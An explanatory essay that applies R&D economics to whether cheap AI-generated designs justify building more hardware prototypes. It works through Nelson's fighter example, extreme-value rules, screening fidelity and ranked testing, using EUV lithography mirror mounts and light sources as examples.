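# Whether Cheap AI-Generated Designs Increase the Number of Worthwhile Hardware Prototypes

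## The question and the terms it depends on

Hardware development turns a description of a device into a working one. Engineers usually settle on one design early, build a prototype, test it and revise. They settle early partly because a full set of drawings, part lists and circuit layouts takes skilled people weeks or months to produce. AI systems have begun to do that work cheaply. In Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026), the AI model Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* describes models that help engineers design, simulate and build physical products.

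Suppose an AI system generates a thousand complete designs for a chipmaking-machine maker's next model, at almost no cost. Nobody has built any of them, so nobody knows which ones work. Building five hundred would probably bankrupt the maker, but it is much less clear whether it should still build only one, or now build five or fifty.

The choice bears on how fast the supply of computing power can grow. Chipmakers use lithography tools to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. How fine a pattern a tool can print depends partly on its numerical aperture, a measure of how much light its optics collect and focus. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, a new optical design raised the numerical aperture of the company's latest EUV machines from 0.33 to 0.55, and that increase alone shrinks the smallest printable feature by 40%. Someone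 had to build and test those optics before any chipmaker could use them. The choice matters more in an AI takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and, possibly, industrial growth. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion*, describe the industrial part as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that a factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because someone has to find, carry out and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. If better lithography tools also need several rounds of prototypes, a sudden abundance of designs will speed up the supply of chips only as far as building and testing can keep up.

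### The terms, with a mirror mount as the example

The mount that holds a mirror in place is easier to consider than a whole lithography machine. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so ZEISS, the German company that supplies ASML's optics, designed an optical system that works in a vacuum and uses only mirrors. It weighs about 3.5 tons and has more than 35,000 parts. According to ASML, each optical element has to stay within a nanometre of its correct position while intense pulses of light warm and distort the system. Bihr (2022), of Carl Zeiss SMT, says the system controls mirror tilt to better than a nanoradian, an angle that spans about 40 centimetres at the distance of the Moon.

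A *design* is a specification of a device that is complete enough to build from. For the mount, that means every dimension, the alloy, the adhesive, the sensors and actuators, and the order of assembly. A *prototype* is a physical device built to test how well a design works.

Suppose the AI produces 1,000 designs for the mount. These form the *design pool*, whose size is N. *Screening* means ranking them by simulation or prediction before any are built. If the maker then builds and tests the five best-ranked designs in parallel, it is running five *branches*. The *optimal number of branches*, n*, is the number at which one more branch would cost more than the value it is expected to add. Cheap AI design raises N, but its effect on n* is disputed.

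*Evaluation capacity* is the number of prototypes that the maker can properly test in a given time. If the maker owns one vacuum test stand and a thorough test of a mount takes three weeks, it can test about 17 mounts a year. Testing 500 prototypes would take almost 29 years, and most would be obsolete before they were tested.

The word "prototypes" is also ambiguous, because five mounts on a bench may be five variants or five copies of one variant. *Design and Test of Small Mirror Supports for Harsh Environments* (Huie, Mears and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from space optics, where the demands differ from those of lithography but the engineering problem is similar. The team drew four candidate mounts. One followed a filter holder from the OSIRIS-REx space probe, and the others varied the shape and placement of the flexures, the thin springy arms that hold the optic. The team then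 merged features of two candidates into a single design. The paper's list of test equipment gives the test article's serial numbers as 1 to 5, evidently five copies of that design. In the terms above, the team had a pool of at least four concepts, five prototypes and one branch.

Copies of a prototype show how much units differ because of machining and gluing, and they let engineers break one while keeping the rest. But if the flexures are too thin in the drawing, they are too thin in every copy, and a sixth copy will not show whether a different shape would have worked better. A duplicate design adds no value at all, as Trammell notes of two copies of the same blueprint. A thousand AI designs that differ only in the position of a screw hole would be worth little more than one.

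### From specification to tested prototype

A mount passes through seven steps before its maker knows whether it works.

| Step | For the mirror mount | What the step mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Fix the mirror's size, the allowable drift and the loads the mount must survive | Judgement and agreement with the teams building neighbouring parts |
| Design | Choose the geometry, metal and adhesive, and draw every part | Software |
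| Simulation | Calculate stress, vibration and distortion from heat | Software and computing time |
| Fabrication | Cut the flexures and make the fittings | Materials, machine tools and machinists |
| Assembly | Bond the mirror, fit the sensors, align the parts | Clean conditions, careful handling and curing time |
| Test | Measure position and survival under heat, vacuum and vibration | Instruments and elapsed time |
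| Redesign | Change whatever failed | Software, after the test results arrive |

Software can make design and simulation very cheap, and can also lower the cost of specification and redesign, though by less. For the mirror supports, Huie and colleagues compared three metals and four adhesives on paper. When a mount and its mirror expand by different amounts, they stress the glue between them. With the epoxy they eventually chose, the calculated stress in the joint was about 9,500 pounds per square inch for an aluminium mount and about 600 for Invar, an alloy that hardly expands with heat. This calculation takes seconds, and it gave a strong reason to avoid aluminium before anyone had to cut any metal. In a later simulation of launch vibration, the peak stress at the base of the flexures was about a seventh of what Invar can bear. An AI system could run both calculations for every design in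 a large pool.

Software can go further than this with larger structures. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) introduces *The AI Engineer*, a system that started from requirements in ordinary language and ran its own loop of simulation and replanning. The system designed a foundation for a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine that uses 8.1% less steel per unit of capacity than a design optimised by human engineers. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave the design approval in principle. Producing the design did not involve buying the steel or installing the foundation at sea.

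Some researchers also want software to replace part of the test. In *Predictive Prototyping*, Yong (2026) gave a language model sketches of various products, asked it to predict their cost, performance and usability, and compared its answers with results from physical prototypes. Such predictions are a form of screening. Yong also notes that simulation saves money, but that engineers may still be unable to test some things until they have an integrated prototype.

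Cheap design affects fabrication and assembly less. In *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, an essay in the newsletter of the investment firm a16z, Keil (2026) writes that after an engineer draws a bracket, a machinist still has to choose the block of metal, the way to clamp it, the cutting tools and the cutting strategy. Those choices introduce variation. Parts that each match their drawings may still not fit together, because small errors add up across an assembly. A shortage of even an ordinary component can also delay work. In 2006, a test firing of SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket was delayed because a capacitor was in stock only at a shop some 6,000 miles away.

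Testing sometimes needs equipment that does not exist yet. When Zeiss began work on the mirrors for the 0.55-aperture machines, no instrument could measure them accurately enough, so Zeiss and ASML had to develop one in parallel with the optics. Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production* reports that it weighs 150 tons and has vacuum chambers about five metres across. A thousand new mirror designs would all have to be measured on machines like that. Even simple tests can miss their intended conditions. On the first drop of their shock test, Huie and colleagues aimed for 500 times the acceleration of gravity and got 730.

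Some tests also take a long time however much equipment the maker owns. An EUV tool makes its light from tin plasma, and a flow of gas protects the large collector mirror from stray tin. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, ASML's sources typically run for well over a year before the collector needs replacing. An engineer who thinks a new gas pump will double that period has to run it for more than two years to check, or find a trustworthy way of ageing the mirror faster. The maker can test several pumps at once (*parallel testing*), but then it can't use the results from one to improve the design of another. Testing them one after another (*serial testing*) lets each result guide the next design, but takes much longer.

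### Two opposed answers

Some people expect cheap designs to lead to many more prototypes. On this "build more" view, teams carried one variant forward because they could work out only one, and they never learned how the alternatives would have performed. *The Systems Paper is Dead. Long Live the Systems Paper* (2026) argues that computing systems researchers who could once build only one system can now build whole families of prototypes and measure the trade-offs between them. But these prototypes are mostly code, so AI makes them cheap to build as well as to design. Physical things can also be prototyped in large numbers if they are small and easy to make. For Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), two laboratories tested 211 AI-designed proteins, whereas building that many prototype lithography machines would be impractical.

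Supporters of building more can also point out that a new variant can reuse existing parts. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) presents a method for choosing what to build next. The method tracks the components a team has already made and assigns different costs to tweaking a part, swapping in an existing one or creating a new one. In simulations and a user study, it lowered costs without hurting performance. A maker of mirror mounts could similarly try several sets of flexures on one adjustable stage.

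The opposing "bottleneck" view is that the limiting step has always been something other than design. Keil expects AI systems to surpass human hardware engineers soon, perhaps very soon, but still thinks most of the work will remain in sourcing, machining, assembly and dealing with outside suppliers. *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report, presents a similarly hopeful view of faster design and adds that AI-generated designs must meet the same validation requirements as any others.

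Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, puts a number on the bottleneck view with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Duraisamy guesses that AI could address about 30% of the bottleneck in commercial aviation, but allows that the shares could shift as AI improves. Even if that 30% took no time, the whole process would go only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times faster, because manufacturers would still have to build prototypes and run thousands of hours of physical tests. This formula limits only how fast a project can finish. A maker with enough money and test stands could run five branches in the same calendar time as one, which would gain little speed but might lead to a better mount.

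So which view is right depends on facts about the particular machine. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation's work on US Air Force research, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel development is most clearly worthwhile when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, when it is very unsure which alternative is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. A radically new mirror mount may well meet those conditions, but a complete lithography machine fails the last one because a prototype would account for most of the system's cost.

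The quality of simulation also matters, and better simulation could either strengthen or weaken the case for building many prototypes. *Engineering as Code* (2026) argues that AI lags in physical engineering mainly because designs lack a text-based form that software can check, and only secondarily because physics is hard. If that is right, AI could soon try out hardware ideas much as it tries out code, making it easier to explore more of them. Trammell similarly suggests that an accurate simulator of a production line would let engineers test many changes to a factory at once. But a simulator good enough to pick the best mount out of a thousand would also remove much of the reason to build the runners-up. The case for building many prototypes is strongest when simulation can rule out the hopeless designs but can't identify the best of the good ones.

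Building more of the designs makes more sense if they are independent of each other, but today's AI systems are poor at producing independent designs. Trammell observes that instances of the same model have highly correlated biases, so five mounts from one model may all rest on the same wrong assumption about how an adhesive behaves in a vacuum. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when a single cause makes all the designs fail together. Building more also makes more sense when a maker has spare capacity to evaluate the prototypes. A maker whose test stands sit idle for half the year can add a second or third variant fairly easily. If there is a queue for its only measuring machine, each added prototype delays something else.

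## How the cost of each prototype limits how many are worth building

Two years after the RAND study, Nelson published a worked example about fighter aircraft, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells with its numbers. The Air Force has several competing designs for a new fighter, each with a 0.4 chance of being good. Building and flying a prototype of one design costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Turning a good design into a working fighter then costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while a poor one costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. The Air Force builds n prototypes at the same time, then finishes a good one if there is one and a poor one otherwise.

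With one branch, the expected cost is $10 million + 0.4 × $50 million + 0.6 × $100 million, or $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. A second branch costs another $10 million but lowers the chance that every design is poor from 0.6 to 0.36, which saves an average of $12 million in later development. Two branches therefore cost $88 million, slightly less than one, and finish about seven months sooner. A third branch costs more than it saves in development but shortens the expected time by another four months. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three branches are best.

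| Branches | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

If each branch costs c million dollars, the last column is

cn + 90 + 80 × 0.6ⁿ

The 90 combines the $50 million of development and 40 months of waiting that the Air Force incurs even when it finds a good design. The 80 is the penalty if every prototype turns out poor, which adds another $50 million and 30 months. The chance of that happening is 0.6ⁿ. An extra branch helps only if it is good and all the others are poor. On average, the second branch is worth $19.2 million, the third $11.5 million, the fourth $6.9 million and the fifth $4.1 million. If each branch costs $10 million, the Air Force should stop at three.

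Suppose AI makes design free, and assume for illustration that design is 30% of the $10 million and fabrication and flight testing are the rest. Each branch then costs $7 million, which is still slightly more than the fourth is worth, so n* stays at three. A design share of 31% would have raised it to four. If free design halved the cost to $5 million, n* would also be four. In this example, each further halving adds about 1.4 branches. To justify ten prototypes, the cost of each would have to fall by 97%, to about $320,000.

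More branches also cannot bring the expected time below 40 months, because even a good fighter design needs 20 months of prototyping and 20 of further development. Faster design work might shorten both periods, but by about as much for one branch as for five, so it would have little effect on how many prototypes are worth building.

### What else has to stay expensive

The cost of delay matters more here than the cost of design. If saving a month were worth $10 million instead of $1 million, the Air Force should build six prototypes even at the full $10 million each. Scherer objects to valuing each month of delay at a fixed amount, arguing that a late project loses the benefits the finished product would have brought in the meantime. The larger those benefits are, the more branches are worth running. Scherer also points out that building prototypes one after another can cost less than building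 them together, but takes longer.

Some of the historical cases that Scherer lists fit this pattern. Edison is said to have tried 1,600 materials for lamp filaments. In 1934 DuPont made 81 polyamide compounds in the search that led to nylon, and chose five of them for further experiments. For the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the US military funded several designs on paper but built only two full-scale prototypes to compare. The atomic bomb project is the exception. In 1942 it was pursuing five ways of producing bomb material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and it carried four of them into production. The government accepted this expense because it thought that failing, or finishing late, would be far worse.

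The cost of a prototype therefore has to be weighed against everything that depends on it. *A Lifecycle-Cost Model of Concept Testing* (Takai, 2006) reaches the same conclusion from a model in which engineers minimise a product's cost over its whole life. In that model, the best number of prototypes depends on a prototype's cost relative to that of the other stages, not on its absolute cost.

This is a problem for the "build more" view, because AI may make the other stages cheaper too. If it cut every cost and delay in the fighter example by 30%, three branches would still be best, because all the figures would shrink together. AI could even lower n*, because people build several prototypes partly to avoid bad choices that are expensive to fix. Suppose AI became so good at redesign that the Air Force could finish a poor fighter for $60 million in 25 months, instead of $100 million in 50 months.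 Picking a poor design would then add only $10 million and five months compared with picking a good one. A second branch would be worth just $3.6 million, so even at $7 million per prototype the Air Force should build only one.

Cheap design has a much larger effect when each branch is a long shot. In another of Scherer's calculations, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and one success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the experiments have to run at once, the best number is 108. Cutting their cost by 30% would raise that to about 144. In general, if a branch fails with probability q and design is a share s of its cost, free design adds about

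ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(1/q)

branches. With s at 30%, that is 0.7 of a branch when q is 0.6, as for the fighters, and about 36 when q is 0.99. Scherer compares the 1% case to early drug discovery, in which researchers look for promising molecules before any human trials. A mirror mount that has already passed a stress calculation should have much better odds than that.

### When performance is a matter of degree

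The fighters come in only two types, but mirror mounts can differ by small amounts. One might let its mirror drift by 0.8 nanometres and another by 0.5, and the maker would pay something for the smaller drift. *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) allows for such differences by treating the profit from each tested concept as a random draw. The developer tests n concepts and keeps the most profitable one, so the largest draw matters more than the typical one.

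Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with these largest values. *The Three Extreme Value Distribution* (Hansen, 2020) explains that the distribution of the individual numbers determines the distribution of the largest one, which takes one of three forms, depending mainly on how quickly very high values become rare. The Gumbel form applies when they become rare quickly, as they do under a bell curve, and it gives the simplest rule for how many prototypes to build.

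Suppose the profit from one branch itself follows a Gumbel distribution, with a location μ and a spread β. The chance that the profit is no higher than x is

exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

The best of n independent branches is no higher than x only if every branch is, so the chance for the best one is this expression raised to the power n:

exp(−n e^(−(x − μ)/β))

Because n equals e^(ln n), this is the original curve moved to the right by β ln n. The expected profit from the best branch is therefore μ + 0.577β + β ln n, and the n branches cost cn. One more branch adds about β/n to the expected best. It is worth building until that gain falls to c, which gives

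n* = β / c

*Evaluation of a Strategic Method to Improve Prototype Performance with Reduced Cost* (Camburn, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) describes Dahan and Mendelson's rule as profit uncertainty divided by the cost of each prototype. For a Gumbel distribution, the scale parameter β is about 0.78 times the standard deviation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that β for the mount is $2 million and each branch costs $500,000. The maker should build four, because a fifth would raise the expected profit from the best mount by about $446,000, a little less than it costs.

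This rule doesn't depend on the average quality of the designs, μ, or the size of the design pool, N. If AI improved every mount by the same amount, the maker would earn more but would still build four. A pool of a million designs also gives no more reason to build than a pool of fifty, unless the maker can screen the larger pool for better candidates.

Cheaper design affects n* only by lowering c, the cost per branch. If design is a share s of that cost, making it free reduces the cost per branch to (1 − s)c and multiplies n* by 1/(1 − s). Amdahl's law with an infinite speed-up has the same form, except that s is a share of time rather than cost.

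| Design's share of cost | Cost per mount once design is free | n* is multiplied by | Mounts worth building | Rise in expected profit from the best mount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400,000 | 1.25 | 5 | $0.4 million |
| 50% | $250,000 | 2 | 8 | $1.4 million |
| 90% | $50,000 | 10 | 40 | $4.6 million |

In every row, the maker spends $2 million on prototypes, the same amount as before design became free, but it gets more mounts.

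The 90% row fairly describes much software, including the families of prototypes in *The Systems Paper is Dead. Long Live the Systems Paper*, because automated evaluation can make testing code nearly free too. A mount needs machined flexures, a bonded mirror and time in a vacuum chamber, so it probably belongs nearer the 20% row.

### Which costs count

The c in the rule is the cost of one *more* branch. If the maker has to buy a vacuum chamber before testing even one mount, the chamber's price affects whether the project is worth starting but not how many mounts are worth building.

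Build time can fall after the first prototype. Camburn and colleagues gave 32 pairs of students 50 minutes to build and test a device that would carry a piece of paper as far as possible down a hallway. The first build took 30 minutes on average, but the first build of a second concept took only 12. The researchers suggest that much of the initial time went on learning about the task. A second concept may take well under half as long to build as the first, which makes a second or third prototype easier to justify than the average build time suggests. The second concepts also travelled about twice as far, 12.2 metres against 5.8. But the students usually tested the first concept before starting the second, so what they had learned may explain the gain, and it isn't good evidence for building both at once.

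The rule assumes that one test is enough to identify the best prototype. If tests have to be repeated, c can rise again. *When Does Design Thinking Work?* (Kuraś, Michalski and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams whose tests contain random error. Each prototype was a combination of up to 14 features, and each team had 60 rounds with five tests per round. The researchers varied how many of the five tests went to new prototypes and used the rest to retest the leading ones. Across 24 combinations of problem type, test error and number of ideas, one new prototype per round was best in 15, two in five and three in four. Spending all five tests on new prototypes was the worst choice in 23.

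In the same simulations, teams with 15 new ideas per round should build the same number as teams with five. The teams could already rank their ideas roughly at no cost, but they were short of tests. If the mount maker needs three vacuum tests before it can trust a comparison, the cost of all three belongs in c, and free design removes a smaller share of the total cost.

### When a few designs are worth far more than the rest

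The 1/(1 − s) rule holds when exceptional designs become rare quickly. Each doubling of the number of branches then adds the same amount, 0.69β, to the expected value of the best design. Dahan and Mendelson find that the effect of cheaper testing depends on the shape of the upper tail of the distribution of design values, as well as on the ratio of spread to cost.

Many engineering measures have a ceiling. Once a mount's drift is too small to affect the printed pattern, for example, the maker gains nothing by reducing it further. Suppose the best of n mounts falls short of the ceiling by an average of A/n. Building one more mount then gains about A/n², so more mounts are worth building until that gain falls to the cost of a mount, c, which happens when n is √(A/c). If the maker was already building four mounts and design was half the cost of each, free design would raise the number worth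 building to only six. If design was 90% of the cost, the number would rise to 13.

Heavy tails have the opposite effect. In a heavy-tailed distribution, values many times larger than the typical one are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the expected value of the best of n prototypes grows as A√n. One more prototype then adds about A/(2√n), so if each costs c, the number worth building is n* = (A/2c)², and halving the cost quadruples it. With the design cost removed, the maker that built four would now build 16 if design was half the cost of each prototype, and 400 if it was 90%.

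Scherer illustrates heavy tails with a simulated dartboard of 100 cells. Each cell holds a payoff drawn from a lognormal distribution, meaning that the payoff's logarithm follows a bell curve. The player throws between 5 and 100 darts at random, pays a fixed cost for each, and collects a cell's payoff only the first time it is hit. Across 40 different boards, the average cell was worth $7,032, but the richest cell on each board was worth $334,532 on average, so one cell in a hundred held nearly half the money. Fifty darts have about a 40% chance of hitting that cell, but five have only about a 5% chance, so a player who stops after five will usually conclude that the board is poor.

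Scherer found that it paid to throw at least 100 darts when each cost $4,000 or less. At $6,000 per dart, the best number was 50, for an average net payoff of $149,829. At $8,000, it was 20, for an average net payoff of $80,650. A player with perfect aim would have hit only the cells worth more than the dart, throwing 29 darts at $4,000 each and 19 at $8,000. Not knowing where the good cells are therefore justifies many more extra darts when darts are cheap than when they are expensive.

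The results at the higher costs depend heavily on luck. A random dart can't be expected to earn more than the average cell, so at $8,000 a dart the player should expect to lose money on each throw. Scherer acknowledges that the 20-dart trials seem to have been particularly lucky, and that the surplus could otherwise have been close to zero. The finding that cheaper darts justify more throws is sound, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

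The dartboard also favours more prototypes than a mirror mount does, because the player keeps the payoff from every cell, much as a drug company can sell every drug that works. A lithography company will normally put one mount design into its machine, so only the best prototype counts and later ones are worth less. Scherer's heavy tail comes from the market. In several sets of innovations, the most profitable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the profit, largely because buyers wanted a few of the products far more than the others. Mounts are unlikely to differ that much in how steadily they hold a mirror. A choice between different physical principles, such as several ways of producing EUV light, is more likely to have a heavy tail, because one approach might work far better than the rest.

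All of this assumes that each dart lands independently. Scherer warns that an organisation that favours certain technical approaches will hit the same cells more often and so earn less from the same number of throws.

### More varied designs

So far AI has changed only the cost of design. The case for many prototypes is much stronger if AI also changes the designs themselves. Since n* = β/c, doubling how much the designs vary in value would double the number of branches worth building, even if AI saved no money. If the designs also cost half as much to build and test, four times as many branches would be worth building, and the mount maker would go from four to 16.

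The best evidence on variety comes from consumer products. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' and people's ideas for products that would sell to college students for under $50. The measure of quality was whether potential customers said they would buy the product. The AI ideas were better on average and seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%, but they were also more alike. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, but less varied ideas than people did.

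A higher average is a good reason to use AI, but it raises μ, which doesn't affect n*. To raise n*, the AI would have to produce designs that vary more in value, especially at the top. Terwiesch and colleagues measured variety by how much the ideas differed in meaning, which is only loosely related to β. Two mounts that look nothing alike may hold a mirror equally well, and changing only the adhesive can make a large difference to a mount's performance.

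Terwiesch and colleagues raised the variety of AI ideas almost to the human level by combining ideas from different companies' models, and by giving a model varied personas or design constraints. Cheap generation also helped, because the ideas covered more and more of the range of possible products as their number rose from 100 to 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. This is the most direct way in which a larger design pool could raise n*. But these methods brought AI only close to human variety, and n* would rise above its old level only if AI ideas became more varied than human ones. There is less evidence for physical designs. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) compares the variety of catapults designed by language models and by people, but only as a side question, because the models of the time still struggled to produce even one good machine reliably.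 Current models are much stronger, so that difficulty may already have eased.

More variety can also mean more bad designs. In the simulations by Kuraś and colleagues, teams normally changed one or two features of a prototype at a time. When teams could jump to any combination, the prototypes they chose after 80 rounds were worse by about 1% of the best possible value. Distant combinations were mostly poor, and each one used up a test. A thousand strange mounts could have a large standard deviation just because many fall apart. The maker would discard those anyway, so they add nothing to the expected best. To raise the expected best, the maker needs designs that differ from the current best and have a real chance of beating it.

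### Designs that cost less to make

AI might also design prototypes that are cheaper to build, for example by replacing a five-axis machined part with a flat one cut from sheet metal, or by using a fastener that is already in stock. This could have a larger effect than free design. Suppose design is 30% of the cost of a mount prototype, fabrication 50% and testing 20%. Free design multiplies n* by 1.4. If AI also halves the cost of fabrication, the multiplier rises to 2.2. Even if fabrication were free as well, the cost of testing would limit the multiplier to 5.

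A rougher prototype can save money too. Camburn and colleagues followed 105 engineering students through longer projects, most of them sponsored by industry. Scaled prototypes cost less and performed no worse. Prototypes built to looser requirements were cheaper and quicker to make but performed worse. However, teams that built at least one of these looser prototypes ended up with final prototypes about as good as other teams'. The students chose their own methods, so projects that suited cheap prototypes may account for part of the saving.

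Some of these savings would carry over to a mirror mount. The maker could compare flexure shapes in air on a bench before putting any of them in a vacuum chamber. Scale models are harder to use. A half-size mount of the same shape and material vibrates at about twice the frequency and settles to a new temperature in about a quarter of the time. Engineers can correct for both effects, but they can't always make a glue joint half as thick, and a thermal error of a nanometre may depend on that joint. Rough prototypes are therefore more useful for rejecting weak ideas than for choosing between two good mounts. This fits Nelson's advice to run parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of development.

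For a whole machine, even a large increase in β/c may not justify building more than one prototype. If the spread in profit between designs (β) is a fifth of the cost of a prototype (c), β/c is 0.2. Doubling the spread and halving the cost raises it to 0.8, and the maker should still build only one.

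## How screening a large pool of designs changes what gets built

The rule n* = β/c treats each prototype as a random draw, but a maker that screens its 1,000 AI designs can choose to build only the few that score best. Screening makes a large pool valuable mainly because the first prototype is better, and much less because more prototypes become worth building.

### Selecting twice

Suppose the real values of the designs in a pool follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ around the average design. A simulation gives each design a score, rescaled so that the scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. *Fidelity*, written ρ, is the correlation between a design's score and its real value. It is 1 if the simulation ranks the designs perfectly and 0 if the scores are worthless. A design then beats the average one by

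σ [ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × remainder]

The remainder is everything the simulation misses, such as a glue joint that slowly stretches. It also averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The maker knows the score before building anything but learns the remainder only from a test.

Screening therefore selects for a high score, and testing selects for a high remainder. If the maker builds the n best-scoring designs out of N, and N is much larger than n, the best of them should beat an average design by about

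σ [ρ · a(N) + √(1 − ρ²) · m(n)]

Here a(N) is the average score of the chosen designs, and m(n) is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m(n) is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. The pool size N affects only the first term, and the number of prototypes n affects only the second.

Another example, again with invented numbers, is a new light source for an EUV machine. The values of the designs in the pool have a standard deviation of $100 million, and each prototype costs $20 million to build and test. The table shows the gain from each extra prototype.

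| Fidelity | Second prototype ($ million) | Third ($ million) | Fourth ($ million) | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful screening) | 56.4 | 28.2 | 18.3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 48.9 | 24.4 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 24.6 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1 |

A simulation with a fidelity (ρ) of 0.5 hardly changes the best number of prototypes to build, because it explains only a quarter of the variation in value (ρ² = 0.25) and leaves the rest to be learned from prototypes. The best number drops to two once fidelity passes about 0.71, and to one at about 0.94.

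None of these gains depends on N. The value of the top-ranked design does, as the next table shows.

| Designs in the pool | Expected top score | Gain over an average design at fidelity 0.5 | At fidelity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | $77 million | $139 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | $125 million | $226 million |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $162 million | $292 million |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | $243 million | $438 million |

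At a fidelity of 0.5, screening 1,000 designs instead of ten is worth $85 million, which is more than the maker gains by building three prototypes instead of one. But the returns shrink quickly. In a pool of 1,000, one more design adds about $14,000 to the expected value of the top one. In a pool of a million, it adds about $10, so simulating it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Better simulation is worth more than a bigger pool here. Raising fidelity from 0.5 to 0.9 with 1,000 designs adds $130 million, while going from 1,000 designs to a million at a fidelity of 0.5 adds $81 million.

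The formula slightly overstates the value of extra prototypes because it gives all the chosen designs the same score. In a pool of 1,000, the top three scores average about 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8, so each further prototype starts from a slightly worse design. With that correction, the third prototype at a fidelity of 0.5 is worth about $20 million, which only breaks even. The second at 0.9 is worth about $15 million, so the maker should build only one. A larger N favours more prototypes only by narrowing the gaps between the top scores, and this effect is small. Even with a million designs, the second prototype at 0.9 is worth only about $18 million.

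The formula also assumes that the simulation makes independent errors on different designs. Errors shared by all the designs would make extra prototypes worth less.

### Testing down a ranked list

A maker can also work through its ranking one design at a time. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model an innovator who tests candidates in order of their predicted probability of success, highest first, and stops at the first success. Each test costs the same and shows only whether the candidate works, and all successes are worth the same. Until a candidate succeeds, the best policy is to keep testing as long as the next candidate's probability of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is at least the cost of a test.

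If a working light source is worth $100 million and a prototype costs $20 million, the maker should test any design with at least a 20% chance of working. The number of designs that meet this threshold is the maximum number of tests. The maker will usually run fewer, because one of the early designs works.

Better prediction can raise or lower that maximum. In each of two example pools of ten designs, a better model predicts more accurately which designs work, without changing the expected number that do.

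| Pool | Chance of success with the weak model | Chance of success with the better model | Maximum tests | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shots | 15% for all ten | 40% for three, about 4% for seven | Rises from 0 to 3 | Rises from $0 to $39 million |
| Good bets | 25% for all ten | 70% for three, about 6% for seven | Falls from 10 to 3 | Rises from $19 million to $70 million |

With the weak model, no long shot reaches the 20% threshold for testing, but the better model raises three of them above it. Every good bet is already above the threshold with the weak model, so the better model can only move some of them below it. The maker earns more with the better model in both cases. A light source based on a new physical principle is probably a long shot, while a modest revision of the current one is more like a good bet.

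The number of prototypes worth building changes if the maker has to build them all at the same time. A second prototype then pays off only if the first one fails and the second works. With the weak model, the chances of those are 75% and 25%, so the second prototype is worth 75% × 25% × $100 million, or $18.75 million. That is less than it costs, so the maker should build only one. With the better model, the second prototype is worth 30% × 70% × $100 million, or $21 million, which is enough to justify building two. The same improvement in prediction therefore cuts the longest worthwhile series of tests from ten to three, but raises the best number of prototypes to build at once from one to two.

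As simulation improves, n* can rise from zero and then fall back to one. The earlier table shows only the fall because it applies to a maker who is certain to build something. Suppose that an average design in the pool is $150 million worse than the light source the maker already sells, and that the maker can keep selling the old one if the new one disappoints. At a fidelity of 0.2, the best-scoring of 1,000 designs should still be about $85 million worse than the old light source. The chance that it turns out better is worth only about $10 million, too little to justify a prototype. At a fidelity of 0.5, that chance is worth about $41 million, and the maker should build one.

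In a later paper in *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat this search as part of a longer process with four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, generating a design and testing it. They multiply the productivities of the four stages to get overall scientific productivity. Design productivity, γ, is the chance that a test of a generated design succeeds. Testing productivity, δ, is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. A success takes 1/γ tests on average, so an AI system that raised γ from 1% to 10% would cut the expected number of tests from 100 to 10.

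That is more hopeful than Duraisamy's calculation with Amdahl's law, in which faster design left the physical tests unchanged, because better designs remove some of the tests. But γ measures how good the designs sent for testing are, and a larger pool doesn't raise it by itself. In their example, exactly one molecule in a huge space of N molecules binds to the target protein, so a random pick succeeds with probability 1/N. Adding candidates without improving the model therefore makes each test less likely to succeed. Enlarging the pool of light sources doesn't have this effect, because the new designs are as likely to be good as the old ones.

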